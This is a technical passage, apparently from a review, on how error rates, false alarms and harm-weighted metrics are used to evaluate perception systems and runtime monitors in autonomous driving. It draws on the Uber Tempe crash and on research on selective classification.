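Guérin and colleagues tested two network designs on 27 sets of unfamiliar images, for a total of 54 test settings. Some sets contained classes that the network had never learned, others blurred, brightened or pixelated images, and others adversarial examples. Because the researchers knew where each image came from, they could simulate a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. In most settings with new classes, even this detector missed more than 7 per cent of the network's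 errors. It missed a larger share with altered images and adversarial examples.

Images from new classes are the easiest case for such a detector, because the right answer is not among the network's options and the network gets every one wrong. The share of errors the detector misses also depends on the mix of images. Suppose a network gets 600 of 10,000 familiar images wrong. If the tester adds 10,000 images from new classes, the perfect detector misses only the 600 errors on familiar images, or 6 per cent of 10,600 errors. If the tester adds only 100, it misses the same 600 errors, but they are now 86 per cent of 700. A shuttle on a fixed route probably meets a mix more like the one with 100.

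The choice of event also changed which monitor looked best. Of the six that Guérin and colleagues compared, one called Outside-the-Box accepts an input only if the network's internal activity falls within ranges recorded during training. It caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out as much at spotting unfamiliar images. It caught slightly more errors (77 per cent instead of 75) when the researchers set those ranges without the training images that the network got wrong. The tests used small photographs and house numbers, so the percentages do not carry over to a vehicle. The distinction between catching errors and spotting unfamiliar inputs still applies, and a supplier who reports that a monitor detects 99 per cent of out-of-distribution inputs has not yet said how many of the detector's errors it catches.

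### Images, windows and encounters

The shuttle detector's miss rate was per pedestrian, whereas the monitor's false positive rate was per check. Published rates are often per image, and converting them to rates per pedestrian requires an assumption about how errors in successive images are related. Suppose the shuttle captures three images of a pedestrian before it has to brake, and the detector misses the pedestrian in 10 per cent of images. If the misses are independent, the detector misses the pedestrian in all three images in 1 in 1,000 encounters (0.1³). If the misses occur together, for example because a low sun hides the pedestrian throughout, this can rise to up to 1 in 10 encounters, causing a hundred times as many injuries at the same miss rate per image.

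A false alarm rate can also depend on the unit being counted. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) includes an alarm meant to warn that a driver is about to switch off the automation. At one setting, its false alarm rate was 5.3 per cent when the researchers counted short intervals and 10.0 per cent when they counted longer windows. The paper notes that neither figure is a rate per hour of driving.

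Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, counted false alarms per minute. They built monitors for four planners, which are networks that turn sensor data into a path for the car. Each monitor predicts whether the planned path will bring the car within a metre of another road user in the next three seconds. Because these three-second predictions overlap, a monitor raises several alarms in a row for one situation, whether the alarms are correct or false.

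The researchers therefore merged each run of consecutive alarms into a single event. They called the event false if the plan was not on a collision course at any point during the run or in the three seconds after it. They also merged consecutive moments of real danger into episodes, and counted an episode as detected if an alarm came between three seconds before its start and its end. The results for their stronger monitor, on recorded city driving, were:

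| False alarm events | Collision episodes detected, across the four planners |
|---|---|
| One every 2 minutes | 34–54% |
| One every minute | 46–69% |
| One every 30 seconds | 71–84% |

Even with a false alarm every two minutes, a driver would get no warning of about half the episodes. Episodes were frequent, one every 26 to 45 seconds, because the researchers compared plans with recordings of a person driving, and no car followed the plans. The recordings lasted only 50 minutes in total. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that this is too short to measure a rate such as one false alarm per hour, which is closer to what a product would need.

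The number of false alarms can fall while a monitor gets worse, because when an engineer lowers the alarm threshold, separate alarms can merge into one long alarm. A monitor that sounds continuously produces a single event per recording. A developer who reports events per hour should therefore also report what fraction of the time the alarm was on.

*BATON* (2026), a benchmark for predicting when control will pass between a driver and the automation, sets its thresholds by false alarms per driving hour. At one false alarm per hour, one model predicted 28 per cent of the events in one task, and another predicted 7 per cent in a different task. Such figures look much worse than an area under the ROC curve, but an operator can tell from them how often the system would raise a false alarm and how many events it would catch.

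### Rare events and the price of a false alarm

In the shuttle example, the detector misses a pedestrian once per million km, and the monitor catches nine in ten of these misses. If false alarms are independent, the monitor causes about 1.1 million needless stops for every useful one.

Tests on dangerous scenes hide this effect. For one of the planners that Xiong and colleagues studied, 8 per cent of the plans on recorded city driving were on a collision course. With the threshold set to catch half of those, 63 per cent of the stronger monitor's alarms were correct. They also trained and tested the monitor in a simulator that stages near-collisions, where about 50 per cent of the plans were on a collision course. There, 95 per cent of its alarms were correct at the same detection rate. The monitor separated dangerous plans from safe ones about equally well in both tests (the areas under the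 ROC curve were 0.90 and 0.87). Its alarms were more often correct in the simulator because dangerous plans were more common there.

The researchers then let the monitor brake the simulated car, and the collision rate fell from 64 to 24 per cent. This shows that the alarms can come early enough to be useful. However, the thresholds gave false positive rates of 6 to 20 per cent on the scenes used to choose them, and the simulator contained no ordinary driving, where false alarms could make the car brake needlessly.

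How many false alarms a system can afford is something an engineer can calculate. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, did so for simulated robot arms whose monitors stop and restart a task when they predict that it will fail. Stopping a doomed attempt early saves time, while stopping a good one wastes it. In simplified form, the highest false positive rate at which the monitor still pays for itself is:

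Break-even rate = (failed attempts / successful attempts) × (average saving per failed attempt / cost of a false alarm)

One robot controller failed in 13.7 per cent of attempts, or 0.159 times per success. Taking the cost of a restart as 1, a monitor that tracked whether the arm was still making progress saved an average of 0.079 per failure, counting undetected failures as zero, and each false alarm cost 1.24. The monitor would therefore break even at a false positive rate of 0.159 × 0.079 / 1.24, or about 1 per cent. Its actual rate was 7.25 per cent, so the robot would have finished its work at a lower cost without the monitor.

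With the two main controllers, even an ideal monitor that recognised every failure immediately would reduce the cost only if its false positive rate stayed below 2.0 to 3.3 per cent, depending on the controller. Monitoring was more useful where failures were more common. One monitor reduced the cost when the controller had been deliberately weakened and failed on 34 per cent of attempts.

These figures are times in a simulation, and the researchers chose the time added by a restart, but the same reasoning applies to injuries. The shuttle's monitor prevents 4.5 injuries per 10 million km, and 0.45 needless stops per km would cause the same amount of harm. With 1,000 independent checks per km, the monitor causes as much harm as it prevents at a false positive rate of 0.045 per cent.

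### The threshold behind the rate

Moving the threshold can greatly change an error rate. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor for a detector that locates objects in three dimensions. When the monitor was set to catch half of the events it was meant to detect, its false positive rate was 24 per cent. That rate rose to 64 per cent when the monitor was set to catch 90 per cent of the events, and to 76 per cent when it was set to catch 95 per cent. A developer who quoted the 24 per cent beside a detection rate from another setting would be reporting a combination that the monitor does not achieve at any setting.

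A threshold may also give a different false positive rate on new data. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose theirs on validation data to give a rate of 5 per cent, but on held-out tasks the rate for one type of monitor averaged 26.5 per cent. That monitor was still good at ranking failures above successes, so a ROC curve would not have shown the problem.

Some developers set the threshold from normal driving alone. Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, did this for a monitor that feeds a steering network both the camera image and an altered copy, such as a mirror image, and raises an alarm if the two steering commands disagree by too much. One way is to fit a standard probability distribution to the disagreements seen in normal driving, then set the threshold at the value that only an acceptable share would exceed. No standard distribution fitted for some of the monitors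 they compared, so they instead set the threshold in proportion to the largest value in the training data. This method is simple but does not guarantee any particular false positive rate, so an assessor would want the rate measured on fresh data after the developer has fixed the threshold.

### Runs of errors and the filters that remove them

The shuttle's false alarms were less dangerous because they came in bursts, but a run of misses is more dangerous than the same number scattered over a journey. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), researchers simulated a car following another vehicle and varied how often its sensors failed to detect that vehicle and for how long. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate until that rate reached about 75 per cent, after which more frequent detection made no difference.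 The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect.

*The missing link* (2021) proposes that, for a safety case, engineers first define the sequences of errors that could cause a hazard, then calculate a limit on the probability of each sequence from error patterns in single frames. They need a separate calculation for each driving condition, because the way errors follow one another changes with the condition. In rain that disturbs the measurements, for example, they may be able to treat the errors as independent and multiply their probabilities. Doing the same for a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van would greatly underestimate the risk.

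False detections that last a long time can also be serious. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) weights errors by the manoeuvre they call for. It gives a worse score to a phantom object that causes moderate braking for 24 frames than to phantoms that cause hard braking for three frames.

Developers often use a filter that ignores brief alarms. *LSRE* (2025) reports that one such filter cut the share of frames with a false alarm from 8.29 to 0.98 per cent during 30 minutes of normal simulated driving. Nothing dangerous happened during the test, so it could not measure how many real alarms the filter would delay or remove. *EvoEye* (2026) reports that when its monitor required ten warnings in a row before an alarm, it detected only 34.7 per cent of unsafe scenarios. A false positive rate measured with a filter should therefore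 be reported with a false negative rate measured with the same filter.

### The second of suppressed braking in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes this sequence:

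| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | What the car's software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Detected her for the first time |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternated between "other" and vehicle | Predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 1.5 | Other | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency and began to suppress braking |
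| 0.2 | Bicycle | Ended the suppression, sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

An error rate for this encounter would depend on whether a miss means failing to detect an object or failing to identify a pedestrian. The system detected her from 5.6 seconds onward but never identified her as a pedestrian. The more important failure was in predicting her path. The software discarded her earlier positions whenever the classification changed, so it did not determine that she was crossing.

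Uber deliberately delayed emergency braking because, it told investigators, it feared false alarms would make the car carry out extreme manoeuvres for no reason. It defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s², or a sharper change in braking than a set limit. When the software detected an emergency, it held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over, but it didn't warn the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision, and not just to soften the impact. The car covered about 19 metres during the delay and was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) just before it hit the pedestrian.

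This design relied on an attentive operator, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and inadequate operator supervision among the contributing factors. It accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system under development, but concluded that ruling out emergency braking whenever a crash was unavoidable had made testing on public roads riskier. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted automatic braking during autonomous driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three.

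After the crash, Uber gradually removed the suppression and reported no increase in false alarms. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, compared with up to 45 mph before, so this does not show that the old system could have done without the suppression at its old speeds. The case does show that a design can achieve few false alarms by leaving real emergencies to a backup. The suppression would have lowered the car's measured false positive rate, which would not have reflected how often the backup failed.

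### Where error rates help

Error rates work well for comparing two versions of a component on the same data. Xiong and colleagues set each monitor to the same number of false alarm events per minute, then compared how many episodes each detected. They estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole 20-second scenes, because neighbouring frames are too alike to count as independent evidence. For one planner, the stronger monitor detected 16 percentage points more episodes than a simpler version at one false alarm every 30 seconds, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 28 points. At one false alarm every two minutes, the difference was 12 points, but the interval ran from −1 to 24, so it could have been due to chance.

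A score can still do well in such comparisons for an irrelevant reason. In the robot tests by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, every failed attempt ran until the time limit. A score that only counted how long the robot had been working therefore separated failures from successes perfectly, though it would have been useless as an early warning.

A developer can also find the conditions in which a system performs poorly by calculating error rates separately for each one. With its false positive rate held at 10 per cent, the stronger collision monitor caught 79 per cent of dangerous plans when one planner had detected the object in its path, but only 17.5 per cent when the planner had missed it. The overall detection rate would hide this weakness, even though these missed objects are the cases where the monitor is most needed.

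Error rates are inputs to a model of the whole system. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), where MTBF stands for mean time between failures, links perception errors to what the vehicle does. A false detection can cause unwanted braking, and a miss can mean the car doesn't brake when it should. The model treats some errors in distance or speed like misses, because they also make a dangerous situation look safe. A detection that places a pedestrian 20 metres too far away may count as a true positive and still lead to a collision. For the shuttle, such a model would need the miss rate per encounter in each condition, the size of the distance errors, the number of separate needless stops per km, and the chance that each kind of error injures someone.

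## Weighting perception errors by the harm they can cause

Engineers can improve on plain error rates without modelling the whole vehicle by giving more weight to errors that could hurt someone. Researchers have proposed many ways of doing this for the detectors in cars. Some weight each object by its distance and speed. Others are based on whether the detector places an object too far away, how hard the car would have to brake, or how much the error changes the car's planned path.

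### How the standard scores count a miss

A detector outputs a box and a confidence score for each object it detects. The tester compares these boxes with boxes that people have drawn around the real objects, and usually counts two boxes as a match if their overlap is at least 50 or 70 per cent of the total area they cover. Recall is the fraction of real objects that have a match, and precision is the fraction of the detector's boxes that have one.

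Because both change with the confidence threshold, testers get a single score by lowering the threshold step by step and adding up the precision at each step, weighted by the recall gained. The result is average precision (AP):

AP = sum of (recall now − recall at the previous step) × precision now

Suppose a scene contains four real objects. From most to least confident, the detector's reports are right, right, wrong and right, and it misses the fourth object. Each correct report raises recall by 0.25, at precisions of 1, 1 and 0.75, so AP is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75), or about 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP), the figure usually reported for a detector, is the average of AP over classes such as cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

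In this example AP is 0.69 whichever object the detector failed to find. A missed object lowers the score for its class, such as cars or pedestrians, by the same amount whether or not it was in the vehicle's path. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) points out that missing a distant parked car, which may fill only a few pixels, counts as much as missing a car that brakes hard just ahead.

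### A missed child and a missed parked car

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give each object a weight between 0 and 1, which they call its criticality. They calculate it from the object's distance now (d), the closest it will come if it and the car both keep their present velocity (r), and the time until then (t). The tester chooses a limit for each quantity, beyond which it adds nothing to the weight:

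Distance score = 1 − (d / distance limit)², or 0 beyond the limit

The scores for r and t have the same form. The three combine as follows:

Weight = 1 − (1 − distance score) × (1 − closest-pass score) × (1 − time score)

Weighted recall is then the total weight of the detected objects divided by the total weight of all real objects. (The full version also uses the detector's own estimates of position and speed, which this example takes to be accurate.)

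In an invented scene, a car travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and its detector finds two of four objects. The narrow limits are 30 m, 10 m and 4 seconds, and the wide limits are 50 m, 20 m and 8 seconds.

| Object | Detected | d | r | t | Weight, narrow limits | Weight, wide limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child standing in the car's path | No | 15 m | 0 m | 1.5 s | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Parked car across the street | No | 41 m | 9 m | 4 s | 0.19 | 0.97 |
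| Van at the kerb | Yes | 13 m | 5 m | 1.2 s | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Faster car pulling away | Yes | 25 m | – | – | 0.31 | 0.75 |

With the narrow limits, the parked car's distance and time scores are both zero and its closest-pass score is 1 − (9/10)² = 0.19, so its weight is 0.19. The car pulling away gets only a distance score because it is not getting closer.

Now suppose the developer has time to fix only one of the two misses:

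| | Plain recall | Weighted recall, narrow limits | Weighted recall, wide limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both missed | 50% | 52% | 47% |
| Parked car fixed | 75% | 60% | 73% |
| Child fixed | 75% | 92% | 74% |

Plain recall gives no reason to fix the missed detection of the child first. Weighted recall gives a strong reason when its limits are narrow, but almost none when they are wide, because nearly everything in the scene then counts as critical.

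Ceccarelli and Montecchi tried 1,500 sets of limits, including both of these, on nine detectors, using nuScenes, a public collection of driving recorded in Boston and Singapore. Weighting changed the ranking of the detectors under 567 of the 1,500 sets with the strictest rule for matching boxes, and under 1,425 with the loosest. Some changes were very small, such as one case in which the detector with the highest ordinary AP lost first place by 0.790 to 0.789. They advise choosing the limits to suit the needs of the application, and an assessor can ask whether the developer chose them that way before seeing the results.

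Another weakness of the formula is that a single score of 1 gives an object the full weight, so a stationary object directly in line with the car counts as much at 50 m as at 5 m. The weight also does not depend on what the object is, so an empty cardboard box in the child's place would have a weight of 1 too.

### Time to collision and the severity of the crash

The most widely used measure of urgency is time to collision (TTC), which John Hayward introduced in 1972:

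TTC = distance / closing speed

For the child, this is 15 / 10 = 1.5 seconds. The calculation assumes that everyone keeps their current speed and direction, so a child on the pavement has no TTC until they step out.

*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated accident scenes to test how well time to collision (TTC) identifies critical pedestrians, the ones a car must not miss. Of the pedestrians TTC flagged, 99 per cent were critical, but it flagged only 3 per cent of all the critical ones. A related measure, time to accident, flagged 97 per cent of the critical pedestrians, but only 9 per cent of those it flagged were critical. The researchers' own metric, which allows for sudden changes of direction, flagged 45 per cent of the critical pedestrians, and 96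 per cent of those it flagged were critical. These percentages depend on how the researchers labelled critical pedestrians, for which there is no standard definition. They based their labels partly on the area each road user could reach and partly on older metrics, including TTC.

Urgency is only half of harm. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, describe a metric, first presented in 2020, that also considers injury. It works in four steps:

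1. Calculate an ordinary quality score from the misses, the false detections and how well the boxes overlap, with stricter demands for nearby objects.
2. Predict where everyone will be for slightly longer than the car needs to stop. A missed object is safety-critical if it comes within a set safe distance during that time.
3. Estimate the impact speed of the possible collision and choose a factor: 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injury, 0.5 for serious injury and 0 for probable death. Multiply the quality score by the worst factor in the image.
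4. Reduce the score further if the detector was slow to find objects that had come within the safe distance.

Volk and colleagues raised the speeds in one recorded street scene to make a collision possible. A detector found five of the scene's nine objects and made no false detections, for a recall of 56 per cent and a precision of 100 per cent. Its safety score was 0 because one of the objects it missed was a cyclist whom the car could have killed. The safety score can also rank detectors differently from mAP. On the same collection of recordings, the detector Faster-RCNN had a higher mAP than YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 against 0.48).

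Volk and colleagues chose the four factors by dividing up the range from 0 to 1, and no injury data support halving a score for a serious injury. A factor of 0 also gives one probable death the same score as three.

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, replace the fixed factors with accident statistics. For a vehicle on a collision course, they turn TTC into a criticality that falls smoothly from 0.99 at one second to 0.01 at four:

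Criticality = 1 / (1 + e^(3 × (TTC − 2.5)))

EPSM treats any pedestrian within about 5 or 6 metres as fully critical. It estimates severity using models fitted to real crashes, and the pedestrian model uses the car's speed and the pedestrian's age. At 50 km/h, the model gives an 8-year-old a 62 per cent chance of serious injury and a 70-year-old a 91 per cent chance, which EPSM converts to severities of 0.50 and 0.72. EPSM therefore penalises a detector less for missing the child than for missing the older person. This difference follows from the crash data, but a developer may not want to defend it in a safety case.

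The weight of a miss is its criticality times its severity. EPSM counts the worst miss in an image 16 times and the second worst four times, so that many easy detections cannot hide one dangerous error. It then combines the object score with a score for how well the car detected its lane:

Combined score = 1 − [((1 − object score)⁵ + (1 − lane score)⁵) / 2]^(1/5)

The fifth powers keep the result close to the worse of the two scores. An object score of 0.9 and a lane score of 0.2 give 0.30, whereas a simple average would give 0.55. A final adjustment accounts for interactions between errors. A missed car in the next lane matters less if the vehicle correctly detects where its own lane ends, and more if it wrongly classifies part of the next lane as its own.

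Across 159 simulated accident scenarios, average recall was 95 per cent, while the average object score was 0.70 and the lowest was 0.02. In one scenario, the detector missed a car approaching from the left. The object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 as the car came closer, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. The researchers generated the detections with a statistical model of a sensor, which they used to produce dangerous misses deliberately, so the test shows that EPSM responds to such misses but does not measure how often real detectors make them.

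### Objects reported too far away

A detector can find an object and still endanger the car by getting the object's position wrong. If a truck's rear is 20 m ahead, an estimate of 22 m could make the car brake too late, while an estimate of 18 m would make it brake a little early. The ordinary position error is 2 m in both cases.

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, use a metric called Uncompromising Spatial Constraints (USC) to separate the two. Seen from the car, the reported box should cover the whole object, and it should be no farther away than the object:

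USC = share of the object's outline that the box covers × distance ratio

The distance ratio compares the true distance with the reported distance at the object's nearest point and its two outermost visible corners. It is 1 if the box is at the right distance or too close, and lower if it is too far away. If the box at 22 m covers 90 per cent of the truck's outline and all three points are 10 per cent too far away, USC is 0.9 × (1/1.1) = 0.82. The box at 18 m scores 1 if it covers the whole outline.

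A detector that reported everything as too big and too close would score well on USC alone, and USC applies only to objects the detector found. Liao and colleagues therefore average USC with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), a common benchmark metric that combines mAP with errors in position, size, direction and speed. They call the result NDS-USC.

### How hard the car would have to brake or steer

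The scores so far have no physical unit, which makes them hard to check against what a vehicle can do. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* instead measures a miss by the braking the car would need once it noticed the object. For a stationary object straight ahead:

Required braking = speed² / (2 × (distance − speed × reaction time))

With the paper's reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the car in the example scene would have to brake at 10² / (2 × (15 − 3)) = 4.2 m/s² to stop before reaching the child. If the detector still misses the child at 10 m, the required deceleration rises to 7.1 m/s². At 8 m it reaches 10 m/s², which the paper treats as the limit of emergency braking. The score for the miss, called the maximum deceleration rate, is the highest deceleration required before the detector finds the object.

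For a false detection, the paper multiplies the average braking deceleration by how long the detection lasts, which gives the speed the car would lose unnecessarily. One false detection on nuScenes lasted 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by 7.2 m/s (26 km/h), although it never required hard braking. A third metric measures the sideways acceleration needed to steer around an object.

Depending on the detector and the data, 65 to 93 per cent of errors fell below the paper's thresholds for concern. The metrics also corrected rankings that raw error counts would get wrong. On nuScenes, one system produced 40,172 phantom cars and another 36,239, but the first system's phantoms were shorter or milder and called for a third less unnecessary braking in total. A third system cut unnecessary braking by more than 90 per cent compared with the second, but the total braking demand from its missed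 cars was 29 per cent higher. A developer choosing between the second and third systems still has to decide how much unnecessary braking to accept to avoid a miss.

The braking score can be high for objects that are no threat. The paper's method selects objects that could collide with the vehicle, but it has no map of lanes or road edges. Of the missed cars on nuScenes with a critical braking score, about 90 per cent were outside the vehicle's path, with median sideways distances of more than 20 m. The steering metric helps to filter these out. The paper recommends the scores for "candidate screening and failure mining, not safety certification", which means using them to find errors that a person or a simulator should examine.

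### Comparing two plans

All these formulas require someone to decide what makes an object dangerous. Philion and colleagues tried to avoid that decision by relying on a planner. Their metric, planning KL-divergence (PKL), measures how much the detector's errors change the planner's plan.

They trained a neural network on recorded journeys to predict where a vehicle will go over the next four seconds. For each moment in that period, the network divides the surroundings into squares 30 cm wide and gives each square a probability. The tester runs the network once with the true objects and once with the detector's objects, then measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

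KL divergence = sum over squares of P × ln(P / Q)

P is the probability given the true objects, and Q is the probability given the detected ones. PKL is the total over all moments in the four seconds, and a perfect detector scores 0.

A simplified example has only two squares, one where the car ends up if it stops and one where it ends up if it drives on. With the true objects, the planner gives stopping a probability of 90 per cent. If the detector misses the child, that falls to 10 per cent, and the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76. If the detector misses only the parked car, the probability of stopping might fall to 88 per cent, for a divergence of 0.002, so the measure separates the two errors without anyone having to choose a distance limit.

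Philion and colleagues found scenes in which PKL and the standard metrics disagreed about which errors were worse, and people sided with PKL 79 per cent of the time. This shows that PKL matches people's intuitions about still scenes better than the standard metrics do, but it doesn't show that PKL is better at predicting collisions.

PKL removes the need to choose weights, but its scores depend on one planner. If that planner would have ignored the child anyway, its plan does not change and PKL does not penalise the miss. The calculation also assumes that other road users do not react to the car during the four seconds. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) avoids KL divergence because it assumes real randomness in the planner or the data. If a planner always picks exactly one path, any change of path makes the divergence infinite, whether the new path is a metre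 away or leads into a wall.

### Whether the metrics agree with each other

Two metrics that both measure danger should mostly agree. In *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) compared PKL with Ceccarelli and Montecchi's criticality weights on 739 to 923 moments from nuScenes. They combined the weighted versions of precision and recall into one score, then added phantom cars near the vehicle or deleted cars that the detector had found.

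Both metrics' scores worsened on average as the researchers injected more errors, which is a minimum requirement for a safety metric. PKL was more sensitive to phantoms and the weighted score to misses. But their scores for individual moments were only weakly correlated, at 0.21 with the detector's own output and 0.35 after the researchers deleted cars. The correlation rose to 0.58 when they kept only scenes with four cars or fewer.

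In one scene, the vehicle was turning right at a junction while two cars passed in front of it. One detector reported two phantom cars almost directly ahead, yet its PKL was 0.68, which is nearly perfect. Adding one more phantom car raised its PKL to 20.74. Deleting the car closest to the vehicle from a second detector's output improved PKL from 3.67 to 3.31, because the planned path moved closer to the one based on the true objects, but weighted recall fell from 0.998 to 0.720.

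Rønnestad and colleagues conclude that both metrics indicate safety and that developers should use them together. Their weighted scores distinguish missed objects from phantom ones, which PKL cannot do. However, the study compares the metrics with each other and with injected errors, and includes no crashes.

### Whether they predict collisions

All these scores are open-loop when testers calculate them from stored data. *A LiDAR-based real-time capable 3D Perception System for Automated Driving* (2020) uses the term for any comparison with the true objects that leaves out the driving functions. Such a test doesn't show whether the car would recover from an error or make it worse. A detector that misses the child at 15 m might find them at 13 m, and the car might stop in time. A needless swerve might instead turn the camera away from another pedestrian.

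Researchers can check an open-loop score by letting the detector control a simulated car and recording what happens. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) reports that accuracy on recorded data could be a poor guide to how well a model drove in simulation. Those models drove the car directly from images, and later work on detectors found a closer relationship between the two.

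In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Schreier, Renz and colleagues connected 16 detectors in turn to the same planner in the CARLA driving simulator and ran each on 36 routes of about 1.5 km in heavy traffic. They then calculated how strongly each open-loop score correlated with the number of collisions. Liao and colleagues report a similar comparison from their earlier work on USC. The table gives the absolute value of each correlation.

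| Open-loop score | Correlation with collisions, Schreier and colleagues | Correlation with collision rate, Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| NDS | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| mAP with nearer objects weighted more | 0.96 | – |
| Average distance between the two plans | 0.77 | – |
| Average USC | – | 0.81 |
| NDS-USC | – | 0.93 |

In both studies, a score that took account of danger had the highest correlation, but the evidence for each is still thin. With 16 detectors, the 95 per cent confidence interval around a correlation of 0.90 is about 0.74 to 0.97, so distance weighting could have outperformed plain mAP by chance. Half of Schreier and colleagues' detectors were copies given only half the training, and any score can rank detectors more easily when some are good and others poor. The USC result comes from the people who designed the metric.

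The comparison of plans did worse than plain mAP. Schreier and colleagues used a simpler measure than PKL, the distance between the two paths, and tested only one planner, so another planner might give a different result. They still warn against relying on planner-based scores alone. Distance weighting had a drawback too, because it predicted the overall driving score less well than plain mAP did. That score also rewards a car for finishing its route, and a very cautious car may avoid collisions by hardly moving.

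Open-loop scores remain attractive because they are quick to calculate. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to compute them for a detector, compared with three days to test it in the simulator. A developer could use the scores to narrow fifty candidate detectors to five and then test only those five in simulation.

Weighting can also help during training. Liao and colleagues retrained a system that handles both detection and planning, adding a penalty for boxes that fail to cover the side of an object nearest the car. The share of plans that led to a collision fell from 0.111 to 0.078 per cent, averaged over ten training runs, but NDS also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5. A developer who looked only at NDS would have kept the version with more collisions. These collisions were also open-loop, because the researchers compared the plans with recorded traffic.

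### Why a better score is not an accident rate

A metric's correlation with collisions supports only a ranking of detectors, not an estimate of how often collisions will occur. If the collision rate with every detector in Schreier and colleagues' test had been ten times as high, all the correlations would have been the same.

Liao and colleagues tried to go further and estimate how many collisions better perception would prevent at a junction. They began with 5.48 collisions a year, on the assumption that automated cars had already halved the number. Sharing data from roadside sensors raised a weighted detection score by 7.5 points. They took the correlation between score and collisions to be 0.8 and the typical spread of scores to be 5 points:

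Collisions prevented = 0.8 × (√5.48 / 5) × 7.5 = 2.8 a year

That would leave about 2.7 collisions a year. But √5.48 is how much a yearly count averaging 5.48 typically varies by chance, not how much collision rates differ between good and poor detectors, which the formula requires. If the junction began with one collision a year, the same formula would give 1.2 prevented collisions and −0.2 remaining. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate rests on strong assumptions and call for closed-loop simulation and long-term field studies.

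An accident rate also depends on how often the car meets each danger and how often it recovers from an error. An engineer can include both in a model of the whole system. In the example scene, detecting the missed child raises weighted recall from 52 to 92 per cent, whether a child steps into the road once every 1,000 km or once every million km.

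## Measuring a runtime monitor by its effect on the system

A runtime monitor changes what the machine does when the detector's output may be wrong, but does not change the output itself. Its value therefore depends on what happens after an alarm. Engineers can measure this effect by running the same machine with and without the monitor. Some monitors with good error rates prevent few accidents, or stop the machine so often that it is of little use.

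### Models that can decline to answer

Selective prediction, in which a system uses a model's answer only when the model is confident enough, goes back to work by Chow in 1957. Chow put a cost on each refusal. According to *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019), El-Yaniv and Wiener later left that cost out because it is often hard to quantify, and studied the trade-off between two other quantities. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, define both. When an answer is simply right or wrong, they are:

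Acceptance coverage = accepted inputs / all inputs

Selective risk = wrong answers among accepted inputs / accepted inputs

Their network sorted small photographs into ten classes, and its selective risk fell quickly as it refused more of them:

| Acceptance coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% |
| 90% | 2.43% |
| 80% | 0.86% |
| 70% | 0.32% |

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) showed that a developer can choose an acceptable risk first and then determine how much coverage it allows. In a test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the model answered for almost 60 per cent of the images. For those images, the method guaranteed with 99.9 per cent probability that the true label would be missing from the model's top five guesses at most 2 per cent of the time.

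Selective risk is useful for judging how likely an accepted answer is to be wrong. To compare whole systems, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, prefer to divide the accepted errors by all inputs, including the refused ones. They call the result generalised risk, which is the same quantity as Bloomfield and colleagues' remaining error rate. At 70 per cent coverage, the network above has a generalised risk of 0.32% × 0.70 = 0.22%.

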